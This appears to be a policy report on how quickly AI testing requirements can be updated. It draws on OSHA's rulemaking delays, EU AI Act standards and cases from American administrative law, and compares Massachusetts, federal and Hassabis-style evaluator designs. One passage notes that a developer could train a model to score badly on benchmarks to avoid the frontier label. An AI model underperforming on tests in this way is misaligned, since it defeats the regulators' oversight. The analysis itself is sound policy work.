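The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, is the standard example of a slow agency. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the 58 significant rules OSHA issued from 1981 to 2010 took an average of 93 months from the first public sign of work to the final rule. A rule on scaffolds took 19 years. Insurance Journal's *OSHA Hit for Taking Too Long to Adopt Workplace Safety Rules* (2012) reports that OSHA took about 50% longer than the EPA and at least twice as long as the Transportation Department.

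Only 39 of the 93 months came after OSHA had published a proposal, so a shorter comment period would have left most of the delay in place. Before proposing a rule, staff had to establish that every affected industry could manage the change technically and financially. That often meant visiting workplaces, whose owners could turn them away. Designing an industry survey and getting White House approval for it took at least a year.

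The average includes time when staff were busy with something else, and officials told GAO that shifting priorities were a major cause of delay. But it leaves out unfinished rules, such as one on silica dust that OSHA had been working on since 1997. The average rose from 70 months in the 1980s to 118 in the 1990s, then fell to 91 in the 2000s, so delays didn't grow steadily, as they might if procedures simply piled up. But OSHA finished 23 rules in the 1990s and only ten in the 2000s, so it may have become faster partly by attempting fewer rules.

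Deadlines seem to speed up rulemaking. Congress or a court had set a timetable for nine of the 58 OSHA rules, and these took 55 months on average, about half as long as the others. But Congress also let OSHA skip steps such as public comment for at least three of the nine, which may explain some of the difference.

### Exposure limits from about 1970

When Congress created OSHA in 1970, it told the agency to adopt existing federal and consensus standards within two years, without the usual procedure. Hundreds of OSHA's requirements still refer to or are based on about 200 consensus standards, and GAO found that the vast majority had not changed since OSHA adopted them. Congress had not required anyone to keep them current.

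OSHA's limits on chemicals in workplace air mostly date from the same period. In 1989 the agency tried to update them with a single rule that set new limits for hundreds of substances. The rule took 15 months, the shortest time of any in GAO's sample. But in *AFL-CIO v. OSHA* (1992), a federal appeals court struck down the whole rule. It held that OSHA had to show, for each substance, that the existing exposure posed a significant risk and that industry could meet the new limit. Most of the old limits are still in force.

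An AI regulator that put forty new protocols into one rule could lose all of them in the same way. Some experts GAO interviewed wanted Congress to let OSHA revise outdated limits as a group, relying on industry's consensus standards instead of analysing each hazard separately. That would be quicker but would give more power to whoever writes those standards.

OSHA also has an open standard to fall back on, employers' general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards. In 2009 it used this duty to cite a large retailer after a holiday crowd crushed a worker to death, without having to write a rule on crowds first.

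### Evidence that agencies keep revising

Yackee and Yackee doubt that OSHA is typical. They collected every notice-and-comment rule that the Department of the Interior proposed or issued from 1950 to 1990. The department's responsibilities include public land, national parks and endangered species. If the thesis were right, the department should have issued fewer rules after the mid-1970s, when the courts and the White House had tightened their control.

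Instead, the average number of rules per year rose by more than half. The department turned 89% of its proposals into final rules before 1976 and 88% afterwards. Within the department, the Fish and Wildlife Service increased its output by over 170%, largely because of the Endangered Species Act of 1973, while final rules from the Bureau of Indian Affairs fell by 36%. Yackee and Yackee think that demand from Congress explains much of the variation between agencies, and that budgets may explain some of it. In an earlier study of rules from across the federal government between the 1980s and 2006, they also found no strong evidence of ossification.

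Counting rules has limits because a decision to protect one species of fish counts as much as a costly national safety rule. Agencies may also avoid proposing anything controversial, which would keep the success rate high, and Yackee and Yackee acknowledge that they couldn't test for this. Richard Pierce, a leading proponent of the ossification thesis, answered them in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*.

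In *Dynamic Rulemaking* (2017), Wendy Wagner, McGarity and two co-authors found 462 revisions to 183 original rules at three agencies, or about two and a half per rule. The agencies often made these revisions in response to pressure from the groups the rules affected. So agencies can change their rules, though a revision that eases a burden on companies probably meets less resistance than one that makes a test harder.

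The findings are compatible if rules are fairly easy to revise when the change is routine but hard to revise when it is expensive and contested. Replacing leaked questions in an AI test would usually be routine. Tightening a pass mark so that a model already on the market fails would be more like an OSHA rule, because it would impose a large cost on a few rich companies with good reason to sue.

### The AI Act waits for its standards

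In May 2023, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI. The standards bodies missed their first deadline, in April 2025, and a second that August, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025). Euronews reported that they had warned in April that the work would extend into 2026.

Slides on the website of the Council of the EU give several reasons why the standards were slow to write: they were highly complex and the first of their kind, agreement among so many interests took time, and many of the experts had never drafted a standard before. This inexperience was partly a result of letting in newcomers. A committee that admits more people from outside the standards profession will have to spend more time training them.

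In October 2025 the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures. They asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also let the committee skip the final vote on a draft that had passed its public enquiry, though comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next edition. MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is 'exceptional,' EU standard-setters say* (2025) reports that several key people involved opposed the departure from the usual process.

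The Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk AI in November 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved them from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Its preamble gives the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as reasons. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for hiring and similar uses would have applied.

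The EU could legally have applied the AI Act's broad requirements without harmonised standards, which are optional. Legislators decided that this would cost companies too much, so the lack of standards delayed the requirements for hiring tools by 16 months.

The first standard, EN 18286, became applicable on 14 October 2026, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). This was 41 months after the original request. The standard covers quality management, such as how a provider documents its work and controls a system over its life. It doesn't set an accuracy level for hiring tools. The other standards were still under development later in October.

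As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked for a standard for general-purpose models. If it asked in January 2027 and the work took as long as it did for EN 18286, the first citation would come in June 2030.

### How long each kind of law takes

The table compares these cases with other ways of specifying what a testing duty requires. The starting points differ, so only large differences are meaningful.

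| Kind of law | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| New statute | EU AI Act, proposal to publication, 2021 to 2024 | 39 months |
| Amended statute | Digital Omnibus, proposal to adoption, 2025 to 2026 | 8 months |
| Agency rule | OSHA's significant rules, 1981 to 2010 | 93 months on average |
| Harmonised standard | EN 18286, request to citation | 41 months |
| International technical standard | ISO's estimate of the usual time | About 36 months |
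| EU code of practice | Code for general-purpose models, first meeting to publication, 2024 to 2025 | 9 months |
| Agency guidance | Commission guidelines on general-purpose models, consultation to publication, 2025 | 3 months |
| Developer's own framework | California's SB 53 | No minimum |

OSHA is among the slower agencies at making rules. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* gives the usual time from the start of notice and comment to a final rule as several months to several years.

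The texts that are quickest to change mostly have the least legal force or the least public control. Guidance doesn't bind companies, and the Digital Omnibus describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" because following one creates no presumption of conformity. A California developer can rewrite its framework at any time, but it must publish and justify material changes.

The Digital Omnibus is an exception, because it changed binding law in less than eight months. The August deadline pressured legislators to act. They also had an easier task than the standards committee, since postponing a duty to measure accuracy doesn't require anyone to agree on how to measure it.

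### How much of the time the test is out of date

Whether these times are too long depends on how quickly the content ages. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* describes three demanding benchmarks introduced in 2023. A year later, the best scores had risen by 19, 49 and 67 percentage points, the last on a set of programming problems, where scores went from about 4% to about 72%. But Akhtar and colleagues found saturation only somewhat more common among benchmarks over five years old than among those under two. Some tests evidently stop being useful in a year or two, while others last much longer.

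Suppose that a regulator revises a protocol every U months, that its content is already D months old when it takes legal effect, and that such content stays valid for L months after it is written. Each edition then has L − D good months left when it enters the law. For the rest of its U months in force, developers have to run an outdated test. The outdated share of the time is

(U + D − L) / U

with any result below 0 counted as 0 and any result above 1 counted as 1.

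| Months between revisions (U) | Age on entry (D) | Useful life (L) | Share of time outdated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0 | 12 | 67% |
| 12 | 3 | 12 | 25% |
| 36 | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| 60 | 12 | 24 | 80% |

In the first row, a legislature enacts a brand-new test and replaces it every three years, as happens with an American building code, so each test works for one year and is outdated for the next two. In the second row, an agency revises the test every year but takes three months to put each edition into force, so the test is outdated for the last three months of every year.

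The third row shows why frequent revision isn't enough. According to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft of EN 18286 went out for public enquiry on 30 October 2025, almost a year before the Commission cited the final version. That wait matters little for a management standard, but a test protocol with a useful life of 12 months would be nearly obsolete by the time it became law, however often the committee revised it.

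New York's impact ratio has no such problem. Even if nobody revised the formula for ten years, its outdated share would probably be zero.

Frequent updates also cost money. With six developers, an up-to-date rule saved $3 million a year in the earlier example. An annual update costing $2 million, with the delays in the second row, would keep the test valid for nine months of the year and save $2.25 million, so it would just pay for itself. An update every six months would keep the test valid all the time, but it would cost $4 million a year to save $3 million. (These sums leave out the harm an outdated test could do by clearing a dangerous model.)

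The formula assumes that a test stays valid until it suddenly stops being valid, whereas real tests lose their value gradually. It also assumes that the regulator keeps to its schedule, which OSHA's record suggests is optimistic unless the statute sets a deadline. EPA officials told GAO that the Clean Air Act's requirement to review certain standards regularly had helped them set standards. OSHA's statute has no such requirement.

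### Shortcuts and their price

American agencies can skip notice and comment for "good cause", such as when the process would be impracticable or unnecessary. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* mentions a smaller waiver from October 2023, when the Commerce Department dropped the usual 30-day wait before a rule on sales of advanced AI chips to China took effect. Congress can also exempt a category of rules from public comment or from White House review, which typically adds several months.

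A direct final rule, which takes effect unless someone objects, works for corrections that everyone wants. The EPA's experience with E1527 suggests that such a rule would be unreliable for updating a test that decides whether a company can release its product.

Congress went further for cots, pushchairs and other products for small children. The Consumer Product Safety Commission bases its mandatory rules for these on private standards, mostly from ASTM. Under a 2011 amendment to the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act, a revised standard normally becomes law 180 days after the standards body notifies the Commission. The Commission can stop this by deciding within 90 days that the revision doesn't improve safety.

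With such a default for AI, an updated protocol could become law within about six months, even if the agency was too busy to write a rule. But a busy agency might also fail to notice that the new edition was easier to pass. The arrangement is close to a dynamic reference, with the regulator's veto as the main safeguard, and the veto offers little protection unless the agency has staff who can judge the text. Changes are easier to judge for cots than for frontier models, because an official can tell from reading a new requirement for the gap between two bars whether it is stricter.

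The EU's delegated acts also take effect unless someone objects, but a public body writes them. The AI Act lets the Commission change the 10^25 compute threshold and add benchmarks for identifying models with systemic risk. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object and can extend this by another three. The EU's treaties allow delegation only for "non-essential elements" of a law, so the Commission could adjust the threshold this way but could not turn a duty to test into a licensing system.

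CEN and CENELEC are also speeding up their process. In October 2025 they called skipping the final vote on AI standards "exceptional and temporary", but under CEN-CENELEC's *Improving the EN Development Process*, direct publication after a positive enquiry becomes the normal route for European standards from early 2027. The committee must first consider all the comments, and any technical change will still trigger a four-week vote. A committee in a hurry could therefore avoid the vote by leaving a good suggestion for the next edition. That would matter much more if the next edition took five years than if it came within one.

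A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless someone renews it, which puts pressure on whoever wants the rule to continue. But a deadlocked legislature can let the rule lapse with nothing to replace it, and renewals can become routine, with nobody examining them. The final version of California's vetoed SB 1047 had a milder form. A state agency was supposed to replace the bill's compute thresholds in January 2027, but they would have stayed in force if the agency hadn't acted. This would have avoided a gap but removed much of the pressure to update.

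Updating a threshold doesn't help once the quantity it is based on no longer matters. In the 1990s the US restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by how many operations per second they could theoretically perform. Ordinary computers kept overtaking the limit, so the Clinton administration raised it repeatedly. Eventually the measure became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best. Training compute could also become obsolete as a measure if developers keep getting more out of each operation, and an agency with power to change only the threshold could not switch to a different measure.

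### What courts let an agency change

An agency can update a definition only as far as its statute allows. American judges used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, under a doctrine known as *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Courts now decide for themselves what the statute means, and they give weight to the agency's view only as far as they find it persuasive.

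*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the change with a case about electric motors. Congress told the Energy Department to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and in 2010 the department decided that these included motors of up to three horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above one horsepower was too powerful to count as small. In 2011 a court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the department. Today a court would be more likely to compare the two definitions and choose the one it thought closer to the statute.

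"Frontier model" is at least as vague as "small electric motor", and what it covers changes much faster. Suppose a federal law applied to any model as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. An agency might announce each year how much compute now produces such a model. Unless the law explicitly authorised the agency to update the threshold this way, a developer whose model was just above the new threshold could argue that the agency had no power to set it.

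Congress can largely prevent such challenges by telling the agency to define the term and keep the definition up to date. The wording matters because permission to adjust a compute threshold may not include permission to replace compute with a capability test. Very broad permission is risky too, because the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine requires clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political significance. The Court may also become stricter about how much lawmaking power Congress can delegate.

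At least in the United States, the end of *Chevron* deference weakens the case for leaving a statute open and trusting an agency to fill in the details. It doesn't favour writing the test into the statute, because Congress would then have to pass a new law whenever the test became outdated. A statute can instead be precise about who may change the test, how often and within what limits.

### How open standards harden

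An open duty needs no formal update, but its meaning can still become fixed. In *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927), the US Supreme Court held that reasonable care at a railway crossing required drivers to stop and get out to look if they couldn't otherwise be sure that no train was near. Under that ruling, later drivers who stayed in their seats could lose their cases even where getting out was useless or dangerous. The Court limited the ruling in *Pokora v. Wabash Railway* (1934) and warned against turning standards of conduct into rules of law.

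If the first court to interpret "adequate testing" accepted a particular benchmark in 2027, developers might still be citing the decision in 2030. The two railway cases were seven years apart, which is several times as long as many AI tests stay useful. Europe's duty to follow the state of the art is less prone to this problem, because a finding about the state of the art in 2027 doesn't determine what it is in 2030.

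An open standard can also become rigid without any ruling, as has happened in American hiring law around its 1978 guidelines. Just Security uses this example to reject the common complaint that technology moves faster than law. It argues instead that the law's content was left to technical specifications that no public body kept up to date.

Habit can have the same effect inside a company or an audit firm. A developer that repeats last year's test can compare the results, and an auditor who accepted that test before may find it awkward to reject it now. A test that has become outdated in this way is harder to notice than an outdated citation. Anyone reading a regulation in 2031 can see how old the test is if the regulation names the 2027 edition of a protocol, but not if it only requires developers to "test adequately".

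## Designs that combine rules, open standards and outside evaluators

A law can specify who tests a model and how often, and leave the choice of test to someone who can change it quickly. Five designs under discussion in December 2026 take this approach. They differ mainly in who chooses the test and whether anyone can overrule that choice.

### Massachusetts fixes the interval

The Massachusetts provision is an amendment to an economic development bill. The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026) gives the amendment's text as its sponsor offered it. A large developer must hire an outside evaluator to assess its frontier models for each category of catastrophic risk at least once every 120 days. The evaluator can examine the developer's most capable models and unredacted documents. It must publish its report and say in it whether it disagrees with the developer's own risk report.

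The amendment doesn't specify a test or a pass mark. The state's attorney general would write standards for evaluators' qualifications and could publish ratings of their work, but would have no express power to reject a method. The attorney general would have a year to write the standards, so evaluations could begin before the standards exist.

The number of evaluations the interval requires depends on how often a developer reports. A developer must renew its risk report at least every 180 days and engage an evaluator within 30 days of publishing it. If it reports only twice a year, evaluations timed to those reports would be at least 150 days apart, so it would need extra ones in between, for a total of about four a year. A developer that reports every 120 days would need only three.

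State senator Will Brownsberger's summary, *Economic Development Bill*, lists the amendment as part of the Senate's bill. The Senate passed the $575.4 million package just after midnight on 24 July, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). The House version has no AI provisions. Mendelsohn reports that the bill dies if the two chambers don't agree on a text by 5 January 2027.

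AI companies disagree about the proposal. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Anthropic calls it "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI wants states to copy Illinois, which requires only a yearly audit of whether developers follow their own frameworks. OpenAI also warns that frequent reviews would slow the release of models that could defend against cyberattacks. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Google sides with OpenAI.

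OpenAI's warning about delays is a weak objection to the proposed text, which does not require any release to wait for an evaluation. Evaluators would take up safety staff's time, which might slow a release indirectly. OpenAI's complaint about inconsistent state laws is stronger, since a developer could face a different schedule in every state.

### The federal draft licenses the evaluator's methods

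Two members of the US House released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026. Under the draft, CAISI, the federal centre that already tests some models, would license evaluators called "independent verification organisations". Each large developer would have to hire one within a year of enactment and undergo an audit every six months.

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), an applicant for a verifier's licence proposes its own benchmarks and methods and explains how it will keep them up to date. CAISI can grant the licence only if it finds every element of the plan adequate, and must revoke the licence if technology makes the verifier's methods obsolete. The Commerce Department could also issue regulations on thresholds and methods for assessing catastrophic risk, which would turn parts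 of the open duty into precise rules.

Under the draft's open standard, a developer's safeguards are acceptable if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If the safeguards fall short, the verifier recommends corrections. The draft sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for failures such as not hiring a verifier or denying it access, but not for ignoring a recommendation. However, CAISI's regulations could make some corrections compulsory.

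The licensing and audit provisions would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. If the first audits came a year after enactment, that would leave time for about four rounds. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the draft would also override state laws that specifically target the development of AI models, but not laws on their use or deployment. Massachusetts would require reports on some models that companies use only internally, so developers could argue that the federal law overrides at least that requirement. *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, reports that many observers thought the draft unlikely to pass.

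### Hassabis wants one body to write the tests

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a single standards body. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis describes a body that would write tests and run them with federal agencies and national laboratories. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, frontier models would have to pass them before release in the US.

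The body would also define a frontier model by its scores on benchmarks. That would cover a capable model trained with less than 10^26 operations, which the federal draft's definition misses. But a developer could avoid testing by training its model to do badly on those benchmarks. Hassabis expects the label to carry prestige. That might discourage developers from doing this while testing is voluntary, but perhaps not once a failed test can block a release.

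Hassabis hoped to have the body running before the end of the year (Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, endorsed the idea (Fortune, 2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers a federal agency that could block releases from its first day (Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). The Trump administration drafted an executive order for a self-regulatory organisation, but the effort stalled (The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*).

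In October the White House and leading developers released a voluntary commitment. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) regards it as a step towards self-regulation. The White House also launched an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*.

### How a body like FINRA changes its rules

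FINRA can't change most of its rules alone. Under the Securities Exchange Act, it files each proposed change with the SEC, which publishes the proposal for comment. The SEC then has 45 days to approve the change, reject it or open a longer review. It can extend this period to 90 days. A longer review can last until 180 days after publication, or 240 with an extension. If the SEC misses its deadline, the change counts as approved.

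Some changes, such as new fees and interpretations of existing rules, take effect as soon as FINRA files them, and the SEC has 60 days to suspend them. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules itself.

AI tests could follow the model of FINRA's exams for stockbrokers. FINRA publicly files an outline of each exam's content, which usually takes effect immediately, and keeps the questions confidential but available to the SEC. A body that tests AI could similarly file an outline of a biology test and change the tasks without a new filing.

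A private body that could block a product by itself might also be unconstitutional. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit temporarily barred FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought the firm would likely succeed in arguing that a private organisation can't hold such power without government review. If Hassabis's body failed a model, a public agency might therefore have to confirm the decision before it took effect. The agency would need its own experts to do this properly.

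The table compares the three designs.

| Choice | Massachusetts amendment | Federal draft | Hassabis's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | Large developers' frontier models | Models above 10^26 operations, from developers with revenue above $500 million | Models above a threshold on the body's benchmarks |
| Risk | Each category of catastrophic risk | Listed catastrophic risks | Cyber, biological and other high-risk areas |
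| Test protocol | Evaluator chooses | Verifier proposes, CAISI approves | Body writes |
| Pass mark | None | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | Body would set it |
| Timing | At least every 120 days | Every six months | Up to 30 days before release |
| Tester | Evaluator the developer hires | Licensed verifier the developer hires | The body and federal partners |
| Consequence | Public report | Report to CAISI, with recommended corrections | At first voluntary, later a condition of release |
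| Who can overrule the choice of test? | No one expressly | CAISI | A supervising agency, if it has powers like the SEC's |

### Regulatory markets and graded audits

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, goes further than the federal draft. In its design, the government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Every company must hire a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The regulators choose their methods and compete to find better or cheaper ones, while the government checks their results and can withdraw their licences.

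For self-driving cars, the government could set a maximum accident rate and let one private regulator rely on simulations and another on road tests. If cars overseen by one regulator crashed too often, the government would know within months that something was wrong.

*Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, describes a voluntary version in which AI companies would submit to verification in return for a sign of trustworthiness and greater legal clarity. Companies with weak safety practices would have the most reason to stay out, unless customers or insurers insisted on verification.

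*Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and colleagues published in January 2026, grades audits by how much confidence they justify. Its four levels range from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. The paper doesn't prescribe a fixed set of tests, so auditors choose their methods. Only a law or a contract could make a level compulsory.

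Grading audits by how thorough they are could make an open testing duty more precise without specifying which tests to use. A statute might require a higher grade for biological weapons than for less serious risks, and that requirement could stay useful after any particular benchmark had saturated. But the grade would describe only the audit, so an audit could earn a high grade and still find the model dangerous. Someone would also have to check that audits met the grade the auditors claimed.

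### A biological-weapons test under three designs

Suppose that a developer is about to release a model that may help people make biological weapons.

In Massachusetts, the developer hires an evaluator with expertise in biology. The evaluator can run a benchmark, a red-team exercise or an uplift study, and can test the model before release if it is already among the developer's most capable. If the evaluator finds that the model gives substantial help, the public learns this from the report. The developer can still release the model because, as Ryan notes, the state couldn't use the findings to halt development. But the report could influence customers, other states and any later lawsuit.

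Under the federal draft, the verifier uses the methods in its licensed plan. The draft counts assistance with a weapon only if that assistance is not publicly available, so a high score on virology questions wouldn't settle whether a model provides it. An uplift study would be a better test, because it compares people using the model with a group that already has internet access.

The verifier then has to weigh the risk against the model's benefits. Suppose the benefits are worth $1 billion a year and an attack would cost $100 billion. The benefits would outweigh the risk if the yearly chance of an attack were below 1%. But experts can only guess at that chance, so the draft's pass mark is less exact than it looks. One verifier might estimate 0.5% and another 2%, and no existing test could show which was right.

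Under Hassabis's proposal, the standards body gives the model the same biology test as competing models. Thirty days is enough for a benchmark and some expert red-teaming, but might be too short for an uplift study. During the voluntary phase, the developer could decline the test or release the model despite a bad result. After that phase, failing the test would keep the model off the US market.

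### A better test appears after six months

Six months after each design takes effect, researchers publish a test that predicts real help with biological weapons much better than existing ones.

In Massachusetts, nobody has to adopt a new test. An evaluator could use it in its next evaluation, no more than 120 days away, and publish the result within 30 days of delivering it. The evaluator could also keep using the old test. Its public report has to describe its methods, so critics could point out the omission, and the attorney general might give the evaluator a lower rating. But a developer that feared the new test could hire an evaluator that didn't use it.

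If the new test appeared six months after the federal draft was enacted, CAISI might still be writing its licensing regulations, so applicants could include the test in their plans from the start. If it appeared six months after audits had begun, a verifier whose plan allowed for such updates could use it in the next audit. The draft doesn't specify whether other verifiers would need CAISI's approval to change their plans. CAISI could force a change by finding a verifier's old methods obsolete, but the draft sets no deadline for that finding, and CAISI would then have to revoke the verifier's licence. It might hesitate to do that if it had licensed only a few verifiers.

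The draft sets much shorter deadlines once someone has a result. If a verifier runs the new test and concludes that its earlier finding no longer holds, it has seven days to tell CAISI. The developer then has another seven days to respond. A verifier that has only heard about the new test faces no deadline, and this difference could discourage it from trying the test between audits.

The body Hassabis proposes would decide for every developer at once. He suggests updating the tests perhaps quarterly, so the new test could replace the old one within about three months. Developers would then face the new test at their next release. The proposal doesn't require the body to retest models already on the market, though developers would have to work with the body on critical vulnerabilities found after release.

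If each update needed approval like a FINRA rule, that would add 45 to 240 days from publication, bringing the total wait to roughly 4.5 to 11 months. That would be tolerable for a test that stays useful for a year or two. A test that stays useful for only six months could be obsolete before it took effect, so updates to such tests would have to take effect on filing.

The body might also reject the test. Hassabis proposes that it consult developers on the first tests, and they could argue that the new one was unreliable or too expensive. If the body rejected the test by mistake, that decision would apply to every model, whereas in Massachusetts at least some evaluators might use the better test.

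### Evaluators who depend on developers

In Massachusetts and under the federal draft, the developer chooses its evaluator, and in Massachusetts it may also pay the evaluator. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* compares developers paying for their own evaluations to companies paying the agencies that rated their debt, a system that damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

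The Massachusetts amendment forbids payment that depends on the result and requires evaluators to disclose their funding and other recent work for the developer. These rules would prevent a bonus for a favourable report, but an evaluator could still be influenced by the hope of another contract. An evaluator with two equal clients would lose half its income if one left, compared with a sixth for an evaluator with six. The amendment prohibits financial dependence but doesn't specify what share of income counts as dependence.

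The attorney general could reduce the problem by arranging pooled funding, if the legislature provides money. A stronger remedy would have a public official assign evaluators and pay them from a levy on developers. Neither the amendment nor the federal draft requires this.

The federal draft also protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they have audited, except those over deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few organisations might accept the work, since one disaster could cost them more than they would ever earn. But the protection removes one reason for verifiers to be careful, which makes CAISI's supervision more important.

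A central body would not depend on any one developer, but it could still depend on the industry as a whole. FINRA's public governors must outnumber its industry governors, but the Council on Foreign Relations reports concerns that even the public members can develop conflicts of interest. The same piece proposes that only neutral sources fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested", while developers could fund shared testing equipment. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, argues from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, worries more about political control and prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator under the White House.

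### Competition towards leniency

Private certifiers in New Zealand's building industry competed for builders' business, and AI evaluators could compete for developers' business in the same way. Defenders of regulatory markets reply that a government can withdraw an evaluator's licence if it sees bad results. That works for car accidents, which are frequent enough to count, but it works poorly for catastrophes.

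Suppose a lax verifier approves 20 models, and each has an independent 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe (far higher than anyone should accept). Over the three years before the federal draft expires, the chance that none of them causes one is 0.99^60, or about 55%, so the verifier would more likely than not finish with a clean record. CAISI would therefore have to judge verifiers by their methods, perhaps by retesting some of the models they had approved. The draft lets CAISI order extra audits to reproduce a verifier's findings.

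Publishing reports also makes leniency easier to notice. The Massachusetts amendment would require publication, whereas the federal draft would send the reports to CAISI and exempt them from public-records requests. But the amendment, as offered, doesn't specify what happens if a developer dismisses an evaluator before the report is finished. Requiring developers to disclose every dismissal would make it harder for them to replace evaluators until one gives a favourable opinion.

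### Too few evaluators

The Council on Foreign Relations expects people who can test frontier models properly to be the scarcest resource, because so much of the expertise is now in private companies. The number of specialists needed depends heavily on how often models are evaluated. If six developers each need four evaluations a year, and the biological part of each evaluation takes ten person-months (all invented figures), that part alone requires 240 person-months a year, or 20 full-time specialists. Evaluations every six months would require 10. Other risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control, would need their own specialists.

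Evaluators could reduce the work by repeating only the tests that a change to the model might affect. Massachusetts would also let several organisations each assess different risks, so a biology group wouldn't need experts on cyberattacks. Its attorney general could give new evaluators money and other resources. The federal draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI and let it pay technical experts more than the usual government salary.

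A central body would use scarce experts more efficiently, because one team could build a test for every developer. It would also have access to every leading company's unreleased models, which would make it an attractive target for spies. Spreading the work over many evaluators would limit what spies could steal from any one of them, but it would also create more targets.

### When evaluators disagree

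Two evaluators that choose their own methods may reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and a developer might fairly complain that its result depended on which evaluator it hired. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure.

Different methods can also catch different dangers. If two evaluators each have a 30% chance of missing a danger and their errors are independent, the chance that both miss it is 9%. This benefit requires both evaluators to test the same model and both results to count. If each developer hires only one evaluator, models are tested inconsistently and none gets a second evaluation.

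Combining the designs could limit this problem. The federal draft would require CAISI to set minimum requirements for audits, which could include one common biology test that every verifier has to run before adding its own. CAISI could then compare results across developers, and verifiers could still look for dangers that the common test missed.
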